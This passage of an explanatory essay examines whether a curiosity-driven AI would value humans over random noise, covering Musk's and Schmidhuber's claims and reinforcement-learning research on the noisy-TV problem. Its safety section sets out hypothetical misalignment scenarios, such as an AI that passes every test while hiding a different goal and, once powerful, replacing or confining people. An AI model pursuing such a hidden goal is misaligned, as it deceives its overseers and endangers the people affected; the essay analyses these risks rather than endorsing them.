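# Would a Novelty-Seeking AI Prefer Random Noise to Human Beings?

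## What does it mean to say a curious AI would value humans?

Artificial curiosity is a branch of AI research that rewards programs for finding things out, either instead of or in addition to rewarding them for completing a task. Researchers have built such programs since about 1990, mostly to help robots and game-playing systems explore when the task alone gives them little guidance. Since 2023 the idea has also come up in debates about AI safety, because Elon Musk proposed curiosity as the trait that would keep a far more capable AI friendly to people.

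### The claim

Musk made the proposal in July 2023, in a Twitter Spaces talk about the aims of his new company, xAI. He said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence (an AI well beyond any human in ability) "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that Musk guessed humanity is more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

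Musk also had reasons for preferring curiosity to a programmed morality, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. Somebody would have to choose whose morality to program. Musk also feared that an AI with a clear picture of good conduct would have an equally clear picture of its opposite, so a small disturbance could flip it. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Alexander sees little evidence for the effect, and adds that a curious AI would be just as exposed to it, since it could flip into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

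In February 2026 Musk gave a longer version of the argument to John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He said xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Only something that exists and is curious can do that, he argued, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to spread and last. In his view it would also want humanity to continue, because understanding the universe includes understanding where humanity is heading. He said Mars is rather boring compared with Earth because it is a bunch of rocks. When Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered, "But we're more interesting than rocks." He acknowledged that an AI might not adhere to its mission, and described the goal only as the best he could think of.

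In 2023 Musk compared humanity, as it is, with other objects in the solar system. In 2026 he put more weight on how humanity will develop. Nobody can look that up yet, so the AI has a reason to keep watching after it has learned what people are like now. He repeated this later version to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), he said that a curious AI would support humanity to see what it becomes, and that a future with people on several planets is more interesting than a universe without people. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that by December he was also suggesting that an AI could maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. That goal refers to people directly, so it would not depend on whether anyone is interesting.

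The idea that a curious AI would value humans is older than xAI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on curious programs for more than three decades, offered it as reassurance when an interviewer asked whether machines could one day rule us. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. A year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he said that they will at first be fascinated by life, the history of the civilisation that produced them and the physical laws behind both, though he expects the fascination to fade once they understand these things. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he describes the AIs he has in mind as artificial scientists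 that set their own goals and learn as babies do, by inventing experiments and seeing what happens.

Musk appeals to a judgement that most listeners share, that people are more interesting than rocks. Schmidhuber instead has a theory in which a program can compute how interesting something is. On that theory, humans are interesting because they belong to an explanation that the AIs do not have yet. Schmidhuber's approach is easier to test, since one can ask what value the program would compute for a human and for something else.

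### The objection from noise

Alexander asks this question about one possible "something else". Suppose a company trains an AI to be curious, and the AI's idea of curiosity turns out to rest on a mathematical measure of complexity. Humans may well score higher than moon rocks on that measure, so the AI behaves well throughout training. But random noise scores higher than humans, so once the AI has enough power, it might want to replace people with noise.

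Alexander calls this a somewhat exaggerated scenario. What he does expect is that for most formal definitions of curiosity there is some "curiosity-superstimulus", a thing that people would find very boring and that nevertheless scores extremely well. (Biologists use "superstimulus" for an artificial object that sets off an instinct more strongly than the natural object does.)

Random noise is highly complex by one standard measure, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a sequence. A short program can print a million zeros, or the first million digits of pi, even though those digits look random. A novel needs a much longer program, but still one a good deal shorter than the novel itself, because spelling and grammar make many of its letters predictable from the letters before. A program that prints the results of a million coin flips almost certainly has to contain the whole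 list. By this measure, noise is more complex than any novel of the same length and, by similar reasoning, more complex than any recording of a human life.

Whether a curious AI would care about complexity in this sense depends on how its curiosity works, and for that some machinery is necessary.

### How a program can be curious

Most curious programs are reinforcement learners. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step a program, the agent, receives an observation (a camera image, say), chooses an action and gets a number in return, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the expected total

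r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. In a chess program the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself from its own experience. Engineers commonly add it to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

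If the weight β is zero, the AI pursues only the task reward. If there is no task reward, it is driven only by curiosity, which is presumably what Musk means by "maximally".

To compute such a reward, the agent in most designs compares its experience with the predictions of a world model, the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe next given its actions. The difference between prediction and observation is the prediction error, or surprise. In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber describes a 1990 design of his in which one neural network produces outputs and another predicts their consequences. The predicting network learns to minimize its error, while the other learns to maximize that error. The result is a controller that is, in the words of Schmidhuber (2010), "continually motivated to create more surprising data".

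### Bits, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Surprise can be measured in bits. If the world model gives an event probability p and the event happens, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, a 1-in-1,024 event carries 10 bits, and an event that was certain carries none.

The average surprise to expect from a source is its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because most tosses go as expected. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the measure in 1948 for work on communication, and meaning plays no part in it. A page of random letters has more entropy than a page of Shakespeare.

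Entropy also does not distinguish between two kinds of unpredictability. Suppose an agent has a fair coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, both coins have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. After one toss of each, the agent can predict every later toss of the trick coin but still cannot predict the fair coin. The uncertainty about the trick coin is reducible, or "epistemic", because it comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as the agent learns. The uncertainty about the fair coin is irreducible, or "aleatoric", because no amount of data removes it.

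Most real things mix learnable and irreducible uncertainty, and the amount of each can be calculated exactly. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the next toss has a 3/4 chance of heads, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. An agent that knew which coin it had would still face 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin were fair and none if it were two-headed, an average of 0.5 bits. That half bit is irreducible. The other 0.31 bits are what the agent can expect to learn from the toss about which coin it has.

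People seem to respond to the difference between learnable patterns and noise without any formula. Schmidhuber (2006) observes in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* that babies and scientists lose interest in what they can already predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable despite some effort. The effort matters because an agent has no simple way to tell whether something it can't yet predict is learnable. An encrypted message, for example, looks exactly like noise to an agent without the key, and a stronger agent may be able to learn from what is only noise to a weaker one.

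### Five meanings of "curious"

With these terms it is possible to be more precise about what a curious AI might be after. There are five main candidates:

- Surprise: reward for prediction error, that is, for observations that differ from what the world model predicted.
- Novelty: a bonus for observations unlike those the agent has seen before, whether or not they teach it anything.
- Learning progress: reward for the rate at which the world model's predictions improve.
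- Information gain: reward for how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, in bits.
- Empowerment: reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes, also in bits.

Schmidhuber's theory falls under learning progress. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) defines the curious agent's reward as the predictor's improvements on everything the agent has observed so far, and Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* calls this progress the agent's "fun". Empowerment differs a little from the others, because an agent can have a great deal of control over something it already understands completely. It is on the list because, like the others, it gives an agent something to pursue when there is no task. Musk talks of interest and understanding, words that would fit several of the five.

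### Curiosity as an end and as a means

An agent can seek information for its own sake (a final goal) or because it helps with something else (an instrumental goal). The two goals may produce the same behaviour for a long time, but they differ sharply in which information they make worth having.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, because the robot then has to turn back. Both are equally likely. Another road always takes 20 minutes. Without further information, the robot should take the other road, because the bridge route takes 25 minutes on average. If it can check the bridge first, the trip takes 10 minutes half the time and 20 minutes the other half, an average of 15. The check yields one bit of information and saves an average of 5 minutes. A coin flip also yields one bit, but it is no use to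 the robot because neither result would change its route.

An agent whose curiosity is purely instrumental has no reason to watch noise, at least if it reasons well, and no reason to watch people unless knowing about them helps with its task. It might study humans closely because it needs their cooperation, for example, but that interest would depend on the task and would be little evidence that humans are interesting in themselves. The claim that an AI would keep humans because they are interesting is about curiosity as a final goal.

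Schmidhuber's agents fit that description because he gives them an intrinsic desire for a better model of the world. Musk's 2026 wording fits less neatly. On Cheeky Pint, he treated understanding the universe as the goal and curiosity as one of its requirements, which makes curiosity sound instrumental. But understanding is a kind of knowledge, so an AI that wanted only to understand the universe would still seek information for its own sake. It would also have to decide which parts of the universe deserve its attention.

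### Four things to watch

A small set of cases can show how different kinds of curiosity lead to different preferences. Imagine an agent in a room with four sources of information. It can attend to only one at a time, and it prefers whichever brings it the most intrinsic reward. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Source | What the agent observes | How unpredictable it is | What there is to learn |
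|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | The same empty picture every time | 0 bits | Nothing |
| Static | 10,000 pixels, each black or white at random, 25 times a second | 250,000 bits a second, for ever | Nothing, once the agent knows that it is random |
| Puzzle machine | Ten switches and a lamp; some switches change the lamp and others do nothing | 1 bit for each switch the agent has not yet tried | 10 bits, and then the machine holds no more secrets |
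| Person talking | Speech, gestures and replies to what the agent does | About 15 bits a second in the words alone | A great deal, though nobody knows how much |

The static is a "noisy TV", researchers' term for any source of endless randomness that can capture a curious agent. The figure for the person is based on an assumed 150 words a minute and about one bit per letter, roughly Shannon's estimate for written English. A face and a voice would add many bits, though a good part of those would be noise too.

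The static has more than 15,000 times as much entropy as the person's words, so an agent that valued entropy alone would prefer the static, which is Alexander's objection. The puzzle machine is included as the reverse case, since it produces very little surprise in total but the agent can learn from all of it. The person is harder to place than the other three. Some of what people say is predictable, some is random, and some would become predictable to a listener who knew them better. An agent can also ask people questions, and what they say next depends partly on what it has done. They can choose to fall silent or leave.

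### From interesting to safe

Even if the AI in that room preferred the person, it would not follow that a curious AI is safe to live with. The argument from "humans are interesting" to "a curious AI would keep humans, and keep them well" has five premises and needs all of them to be true. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

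1. The AI really has the intended goal. Training that rewards curious behaviour could produce an AI whose goal merely coincides with curiosity for as long as the training lasts. Alexander imagines one that uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and so passes every test, while its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Given enough power, it might prefer to destroy the solar system, because it can be completely certain about an empty one. Whether anyone can train the intended goal into an AI is a separate and practical matter.

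2. Humans beat noise. By whatever measure the AI uses, a person has to bring it more than static does. The measure may be one of the five above or something that nobody has written down yet.

3. Humans beat everything else that the AI could observe or build. Rocks are weak competition. Patel's worry on the podcast was about what an AI could turn people into, and Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. An AI that can rearrange matter does not have to choose among the things that already exist. Musk's reply is that removing humans would gain the AI very little, and if he is right about that, humans might not need to come first.

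4. The interest lasts. Being fascinating for a decade is not much protection if the AI is around for longer than that, and Schmidhuber, who is confident that the interest will arise, does not expect it to be permanent.

5. Satisfying the interest requires people who are alive and free. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander remarks, and it rarely ends well for the flies. An AI might learn what it wants to know from recordings or simulations, or from people in captivity. Freedom is also a further condition on top of survival. In the October 2026 interview, as TMTPost renders it, Musk guessed that a superintelligence may treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in the jungle, letting them live in their habitat without managing their lives. People in that position would be alive, and they would be free within whatever habitat the AI left to them.

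## Does an agent that seeks surprise get stuck on random noise?

In theory, an agent rewarded only for surprise will stay with random noise forever once it finds some. In experiments, some agents get stuck completely and others only lose time. How much the noise affects an agent depends a good deal on whether the agent can switch it on. Engineers still use surprise as a reward because it takes little computation and works well where there is little randomness, as in most video games.

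### Why the reward for noise never runs out

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave the surprise reward its best-known form. The world model predicts a list of numbers that describe the next observation, and the agent then earns

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted numbers − actual numbers‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors times a constant. In the simplest version, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels.

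One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let x be its next value, m the average value of x in this situation, and p the agent's prediction. Then

expected (x − p)² = (m − p)² + variance of x

The term (m − p)² is the model's own error, which shrinks towards zero as the agent collects data and p approaches m. The variance of x is noise and does not depend on p, so better predictions cannot reduce it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) points out that a curious agent should seek out the part of the error that more data would remove, but it observes only the total.

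In the static from the four sources, each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2. Squaring that error gives a reward of 1/4 per pixel per frame, or 2,500 for a screen of 10,000 pixels (leaving out the constant). The reward stays the same however long the agent watches. Nothing else on the same screen could give a higher reward in the long run, because 1/4 is the largest variance that a number between 0 and 1 can have.

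The same problem arises when surprise is measured in bits. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, note that even with infinite experience, the reward converges to the entropy of whatever happens next rather than to zero. For a screen with a fixed set of possible pictures, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, as they are in static. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the general problem to rewards that mix reducible with irreducible uncertainty. Such rewards may never fade as the agent learns about its surroundings, so they can permanently pull it away from the best behaviour.

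The noisy-TV problem also arises in everyday surroundings. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves in a breeze, where the position of each leaf is almost impossible to predict and makes no difference to the agent. Their examples of distracting randomness also include other agents that move unpredictably and have no bearing on what the curious agent is trying to do, so a person might well count as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues worry about a warehouse robot that cannot stop watching another robot whose purpose it does not understand.

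### A person against static, symbol by symbol

Static delivers far more symbols per second than a talking person, but an agent that seeks surprise would prefer static even if the two delivered symbols at the same rate.

A random byte is a number from 0 to 255, with every value equally likely, so it carries log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprise, however many random bytes the agent has already read. English text also normally takes one byte per character, but in 1951 Shannon estimated that each character carries only about 1 bit, based on a game in which people guessed the next letter of a text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 4.8 bits that a character would carry if people typed the 26 letters and the space bar at random. It also reports a large language model's surprise at 925 Reddit stories, which averaged 2.56 nats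 per token. A token is a word or part of one, and a nat is 1.44 bits. At three to four characters per token, the average is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate.

How surprising the person is depends on how much the agent has learned. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives compression figures for Wikipedia text that illustrate this, since the number of bits a compressor needs per character measures the surprise left after its predictions.

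| What the agent's world model can do | Random byte | Character of English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (all 256 values look equally likely) | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Spot repeated strings, like the file compressor gzip | 8 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Predict text with a neural language model | 8 bits | 0.85 bits |

At the start, the agent gets the same reward from the person as from the noise. By the last row, it gets more than nine times as much from the noise, only because it has learned English.

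The decline probably continues beyond that row. Shannon took his results to show that predictions stop improving after about 100 characters of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated his game with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They found that in many kinds of text the surprise per character keeps falling for at least the first 10,000 characters, although in poetry it seemed to level off. These are averages over written documents, and live conversation may differ. Still, the trend is evidence against the idea that a surprise-seeking AI would treasure people. They would be worth less to such an AI as it came to understand them better, while noise would keep its full value.

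### Adding a television

Agents that seek only surprise do well as long as there is no random noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained such agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, without showing them the score. One version still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. In a largely deterministic world, prediction error mostly reflects what the agent hasn't learned yet, so seeking it leads the agent to new places.

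Burda and colleagues had not seen the agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a 3D maze where that could happen. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn or stand still, and it earned a point only for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a surprise reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

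Simple arithmetic helps explain both the delay and the escapes. Suppose the television gives the agent 1 unit of surprise per step, and an unexplored room lies 20 steps away along a familiar corridor. The agent gives up about 20 units of surprise by walking there, so the room has to offer more than that to be worth the trip. It may do so early in training, when almost everything is new. But each room becomes less surprising as the agent gets to know it, while the television stays just as surprising. The agents in this maze also had a goal worth 1 point to draw them away from the television, and an agent driven only by curiosity would have no such goal.

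Some agents have found noise that nobody planted. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a surprise-driven agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a dungeon and points are rare. The game ran with "sticky actions", meaning that the simulator sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, and the two possible screens looked very different, so the result kept surprising it. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 4,753 for the average human.

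Another natural trap is in Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) noticed that a curious agent trained on this game drives in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite as it goes. It can't predict where the banks will reappear or when the dynamite will explode.

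### Every frame of static is new

Rewarding novelty instead might solve this problem, since an agent should lose interest in a television it has seen many times. Under the simplest novelty bonus, an agent that has seen an observation n times receives a reward of 1/n or 1/√n for seeing it again.

But each frame of static is almost certainly new to the agent. A screen of 10,000 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures. If it had shown 25 random pictures a second since the Big Bang, it would have shown about 2⁶³ of them, almost certainly without a repeat. Each frame therefore has a count of one, and the agent gets the full bonus for seeing it. Pathak and colleagues make the same criticism of agents that count their visits to each state.

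Researchers seldom count exact pictures, because in any rich environment nearly every picture is new. They use methods that also treat similar observations as familiar. An agent soon loses interest in static if its method groups all static together, but not if the method compares individual pixels. Counting does work in small grid worlds, where Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that agents using it reliably avoid noisy TVs.

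### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Several methods still reward the agent for surprise or novelty but are designed not to reward it for noise. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of noise that these methods have to handle: noise that is there regardless of the agent's location or actions, noise that depends on where the agent is, and noise that appears only when the agent does something to trigger it. The third kind causes most of the failures and is the most relevant to a powerful AI, which could make as much noise as it liked.

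Pathak and colleagues designed their agent's world model to predict 288 numbers, or features, computed from each observation, instead of raw pixels. The features come from an extra network, which uses them to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. The network is trained only on this task, so nothing pushes it to encode information that doesn't help identify the action. If static flickers in the same way whatever the agent does, the features leave it out, so it produces no prediction error and no reward.

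To test this, the researchers used a maze from the game Doom with a goal about 270 steps from the start, and replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with action-based features got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. This was a fairly gentle test. The noise could confuse the agent, but it covered the same part of the view everywhere, so the agent couldn't get more of it by moving.

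A television with a remote control is harder to filter out. The picture is now evidence about whether the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the network to encode what's on the screen. One of the agents that the television slowed down in the nine-room maze used these features, and so did the agent that kept dropping dynamite in Bank Heist.

The method also has a drawback when there is no noise. Burda and colleagues warn that the features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The features would probably include a person who answers the agent, but they might leave out a person who ignores it, just as they leave out static, even if there was a lot to learn about that person.

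### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation, the method named in the title of the second paper by Burda and colleagues, doesn't involve predicting the future. The researchers set a neural network's connections at random and never change them. Given an observation, this target network outputs a list of meaningless numbers. A second network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The error tends to be low for observations like those the second network has trained on, and high for unfamiliar ones. So although the method uses prediction error, it works as a novelty bonus.

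The agent now predicts the target network's output for the current frame instead of what the television will show next. The network always gives the same numbers for the same picture, so what the agent has to predict is not random. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, compared with 400 for the surprise-driven agent. Even without any reward from the game, it consistently found more than half the rooms.

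However, removing chance from the question does not stop the static from producing new frames. In principle, the second network could learn to copy the target perfectly, but then the agent would earn no bonus for static or anything else, and the bonus would stop detecting novelty. Burda and colleagues treat this as a possible objection and show on images of handwritten digits that ordinary training does not generalise that far. The method therefore relies on the network doing badly on pictures unlike those it has seen, and static keeps supplying such pictures.

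Later tests confirmed the weakness. Jarrett and colleagues built a maze in which the agent sees only a small square around itself and has to get past four moving blocks. When the blocks moved at random, an agent using random network distillation still explored the whole maze, while a surprise-driven agent rarely got beyond the second block. The surprise-driven agent did worse when random pixels covered its view a quarter of the time. In another version, the pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The surprise-driven agent immediately got stuck doing nothing, and the agent using random network distillation also did much worse.

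Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how much time an agent can lose to such noise. Their maze was a continuous 11-by-11 square divided into four rooms, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. In one of the other two rooms, the agent's observation included an extra number between 0 and 11 that was redrawn at random at every step and that the agent could not influence. One agent used random network distillation plus a reward for reaching the goal. The other was a goal-conditioned agent, whose training pushed it only towards situations that resembled the goal.

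The novelty-driven agent, which used random network distillation, spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and it kept going back after it had found the goal. The researchers also divided everything an agent could observe into 371 cells, most of which existed only because of the random number. The novelty-driven agent visited 91% of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. The noise distracted the novelty-driven agent from its task, but the agent did not get stuck and still usually reached the goal. Its success rate fell by about 11% from 90% in the quiet maze, while the goal-conditioned agent's fell by about 8% from 98%.

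Another way to avoid getting stuck is to restrict what the method observes. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested agents in a world where one half was learnable and the other half random. Random network distillation failed much like plain surprise when it received the random pixels, but it did not get stuck when it received only the agent's position. However, an agent that tracks only positions cannot tell whether there is anything to learn at any of them. Late in training, it still spent only 52.8% of its time in the learnable half, little more than it would by chance. In the room with the four sources, such an agent would lose interest in the person's corner about as fast as in the television's.

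### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

The formula for the expected squared error suggests a more direct repair, which is to estimate the variance and take it away. In the 2022 version of their method, Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the world model output two numbers for each pixel, a predicted value and a predicted variance. The reward is then

intrinsic reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

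where η, a different constant from the one in the formula by Pathak and colleagues, sets how heavily the noise counts against the agent. With η at 1, a pixel of static earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 on average, once the model has learned how noisy it is. The model cannot simply declare everything noisy, because its training penalises it for predicting too much variance as well as too little.

This works even when the agent triggers the noise. In a grid of rooms, the researchers made an otherwise useless action fill about half the agent's view with random values. A surprise-driven agent then explored much less, and random network distillation also did badly, but the agent that subtracted the noise was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers added a button that replaced the game picture with a random photograph. Subtracting the noise clearly beat all the alternatives,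 including action-based features and random network distillation.

The noise is hard to estimate correctly. One setting controls how readily the model attributes its errors to noise. In the grid of rooms, changing it from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states the agent visited from 92 to 5 with the television present, but only from 100 to 85 without it, so a test without the television could easily have missed the problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also acknowledge that the variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar states, which are the ones a curious agent is meant to seek out.

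The agent can also make the opposite mistake of treating something learnable as noise, which matters more for people. A model that cannot yet predict something can improve its training score by predicting a high variance for it, whether the cause is chance or the model's own limitations. If the agent's world model is too weak to follow a conversation, it may come to treat speech as noise. The reward for listening then disappears, although a better model could have learned a great deal. So subtraction protects the agent from static, but it could also make the agent give up on hard subjects, and humans are presumably among the hardest.

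### Making sense of the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the amount of noise. They start with an example in which you bet that a hidden die shows six, and you lose. You could not have predicted this, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which fully explains the loss. You therefore have nothing to learn about the game. Someone who did not know the rules would still be puzzled after seeing the die.

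Their agent measures its understanding in this way, with three parts:

1. A generator looks at the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers that is meant to capture whatever was left to chance.
2. A reconstructor receives the situation, the action and this list, and tries to reproduce the outcome. Its error counts towards the agent's reward.
3. A critic checks whether the list gives away anything about the situation or the action. This matters because the generator could otherwise copy the whole outcome into the list, and the error would always be zero.

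With static, the list can contain the random picture, because the picture has nothing to do with what came before. The reconstruction then succeeds and the reward goes to zero. The response of the puzzle machine's lamp, however, depends on which switch the agent pressed, so the list is not allowed to contain it. The agent has to learn how the machine works, and it earns a reward until it does.

This agent explored all of the maze with the four blocks under every kind of noise, and when its own actions triggered the noise, it did as well as it did with no noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no reward from the game, the surprise-driven agent made almost no progress, while the new agent found most of the rooms. The new agent also did better in a large majority of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, though there was only one training run per game.

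Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward reaches zero once the agent has understood its world, however noisy that world is. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the world correctly and that training finds the best possible settings, and neither is certain outside a simple environment. If the generator fails to separate chance from ignorance, the agent could again be drawn to noise, or could overlook things it is able to learn. The experiments also used a maze and some Atari games, which are very different from a world with people in it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still described robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem, and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

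### How the four sources rank

The agent in the room has a clear order of preference if it seeks plain surprise, but if it seeks novelty, the order depends on how it decides what is new.

| Source | Surprise | Novelty, if the agent counts exact pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 250,000 bits a second, for ever | 25 new pictures a second, for ever |
| Person talking | About 15 bits a second in the words, and fewer as the agent learns | Nearly every picture is new |
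| Puzzle machine | 10 bits in total | 1,024 pictures in total |
| Blank screen | 0 bits | 1 picture |

Ranked by surprise, static comes first by a wide margin, followed by the person, the puzzle machine and the blank screen. The static delivers as many bits in 1/25,000 of a second as the puzzle machine does in total.

If the agent counts exact pictures, a person interests it as much as static does, because a camera almost never records exactly the same image of somebody twice. The leaves outside the window would interest it just as much. The puzzle machine holds this agent's interest longer than it would hold that of an agent seeking surprise, because the machine's ten switches have 1,024 possible settings and the agent earns a bonus for each one, even after it knows what every switch does. If the agent uses a method based on similarity, such as random network distillation, the static probably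 interests it more than the person does, because the person's face and gestures grow more familiar by the hour.

The order changes if one of the last two repairs works perfectly. Static then gives no reward in the long run and ties with the blank screen. The puzzle machine gives some reward until the agent has solved it, and the person stays ahead for as long as the agent can still learn from them.

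## Does rewarding learning instead of surprise cure the attraction to noise?

Rewarding learning instead of surprise mostly cures the attraction to noise. Once an agent has learned that static is random, it can learn nothing more by watching, so the reward for learning stops, whereas a reward for surprise would continue for ever. In tests, agents rewarded for learning have generally resisted noise well. They are not immune to it, partly because learning is hard to measure and partly because an agent can learn some random things, such as the contents of a book of random digits.

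### Paying for improvement

*Curiosity-Critic* traces the surprise reward to a paper that Schmidhuber published in February 1991, and a remedy for its weakness to another he published that November. In the November version, the agent earns the drop in prediction error that one learning step brings:

intrinsic reward = error before the update − error after the update

Suppose a pixel of static is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the world model starts out predicting 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.4² + 0.25 = 0.41. As the agent learns, the prediction moves to 0.5 and the error falls to 0.25, where it stays. If the reward for each update is the drop in error, the rewards add up to 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 however many updates this takes, because the error after one update is the error before the next. A surprise reward, which is the error itself, would still be 0.25 for every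 frame.

If the pixel is on the blank screen and is always black, the error falls from 0.81 to 0, so the agent gets a total reward of 0.81. After that, the blank screen gives as little reward as the static.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later built a broader theory on the same idea. A model that predicts data well can also store it in fewer bits, so he treats the world model as a compressor. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and looks for shorter descriptions of it. Its reward is

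compression progress = bits the old compressor needs for the record − bits the new compressor needs for the same record

Suppose an agent has three records, each of a million black or white pixels. The first comes from the blank screen. Almost any compressor immediately reduces it to something like "a million black pixels", which leaves hardly any bits to save. The second comes from the static and takes about a million bits with any compressor, so there are none to save. The third shows the digits of pi in binary. It looks like static until the agent discovers the rule, which shrinks the description from a million bits to the length of a short program. Only the third record offers a large reward, and the agent can collect it only once.

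This matches Schmidhuber's remark about what bores babies and scientists. The theory also gives the agent credit for making sense of old observations. Someone who learns that a friend was ill last month may suddenly understand a dozen odd remarks, and under this theory all of them count. (Encrypted data causes the theory some trouble, which comes up in a later section.)

### Why progress is hard to measure

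An agent can easily appear to be learning when it isn't, for example if it measures progress on the same frame that its model has just trained on. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel of static, the next frame is white (1), and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that frame falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which earns the agent a reward of about 0.05. If the next frame is black, the prediction moves back down and the agent earns a similar amount. The agent can keep earning rewards this way without ever getting better at predicting static. A fair test would use a frame that the model has not trained on.

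The agent can also mistake luck for learning. Suppose it compares its average squared error over the last 100 predictions with its average over the 100 before. If the source is pure noise with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, the true average is always 1, but the measured difference is typically around 0.2 in either direction. With one source this does little harm, since gains and losses cancel in the long run. But with 100 such sources, the luckiest one will seem to have improved by about 0.5. An agent that goes wherever progress looks greatest would pick that source over a skill that was really improving by 0.05. Averaging over 10,000 predictions makes the fluctuations ten times smaller, but the agent then takes much longer to notice where it is learning.

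The November formula also does not account for forgetting. It measures the improvement on the latest observation but not the damage the same update may do to other predictions. An agent with a small network might learn how the puzzle machine works, lose that knowledge while listening to the person, and then be rewarded for learning it again.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which deals with some of these problems by adding a second network. It works as follows:

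1. The world model predicts the next observation. The agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 counts as much as a fall from 0.04 to 0.02.
2. The agent stores the situation, its action and this error in a queue of fixed size, where new entries push out the oldest ones.
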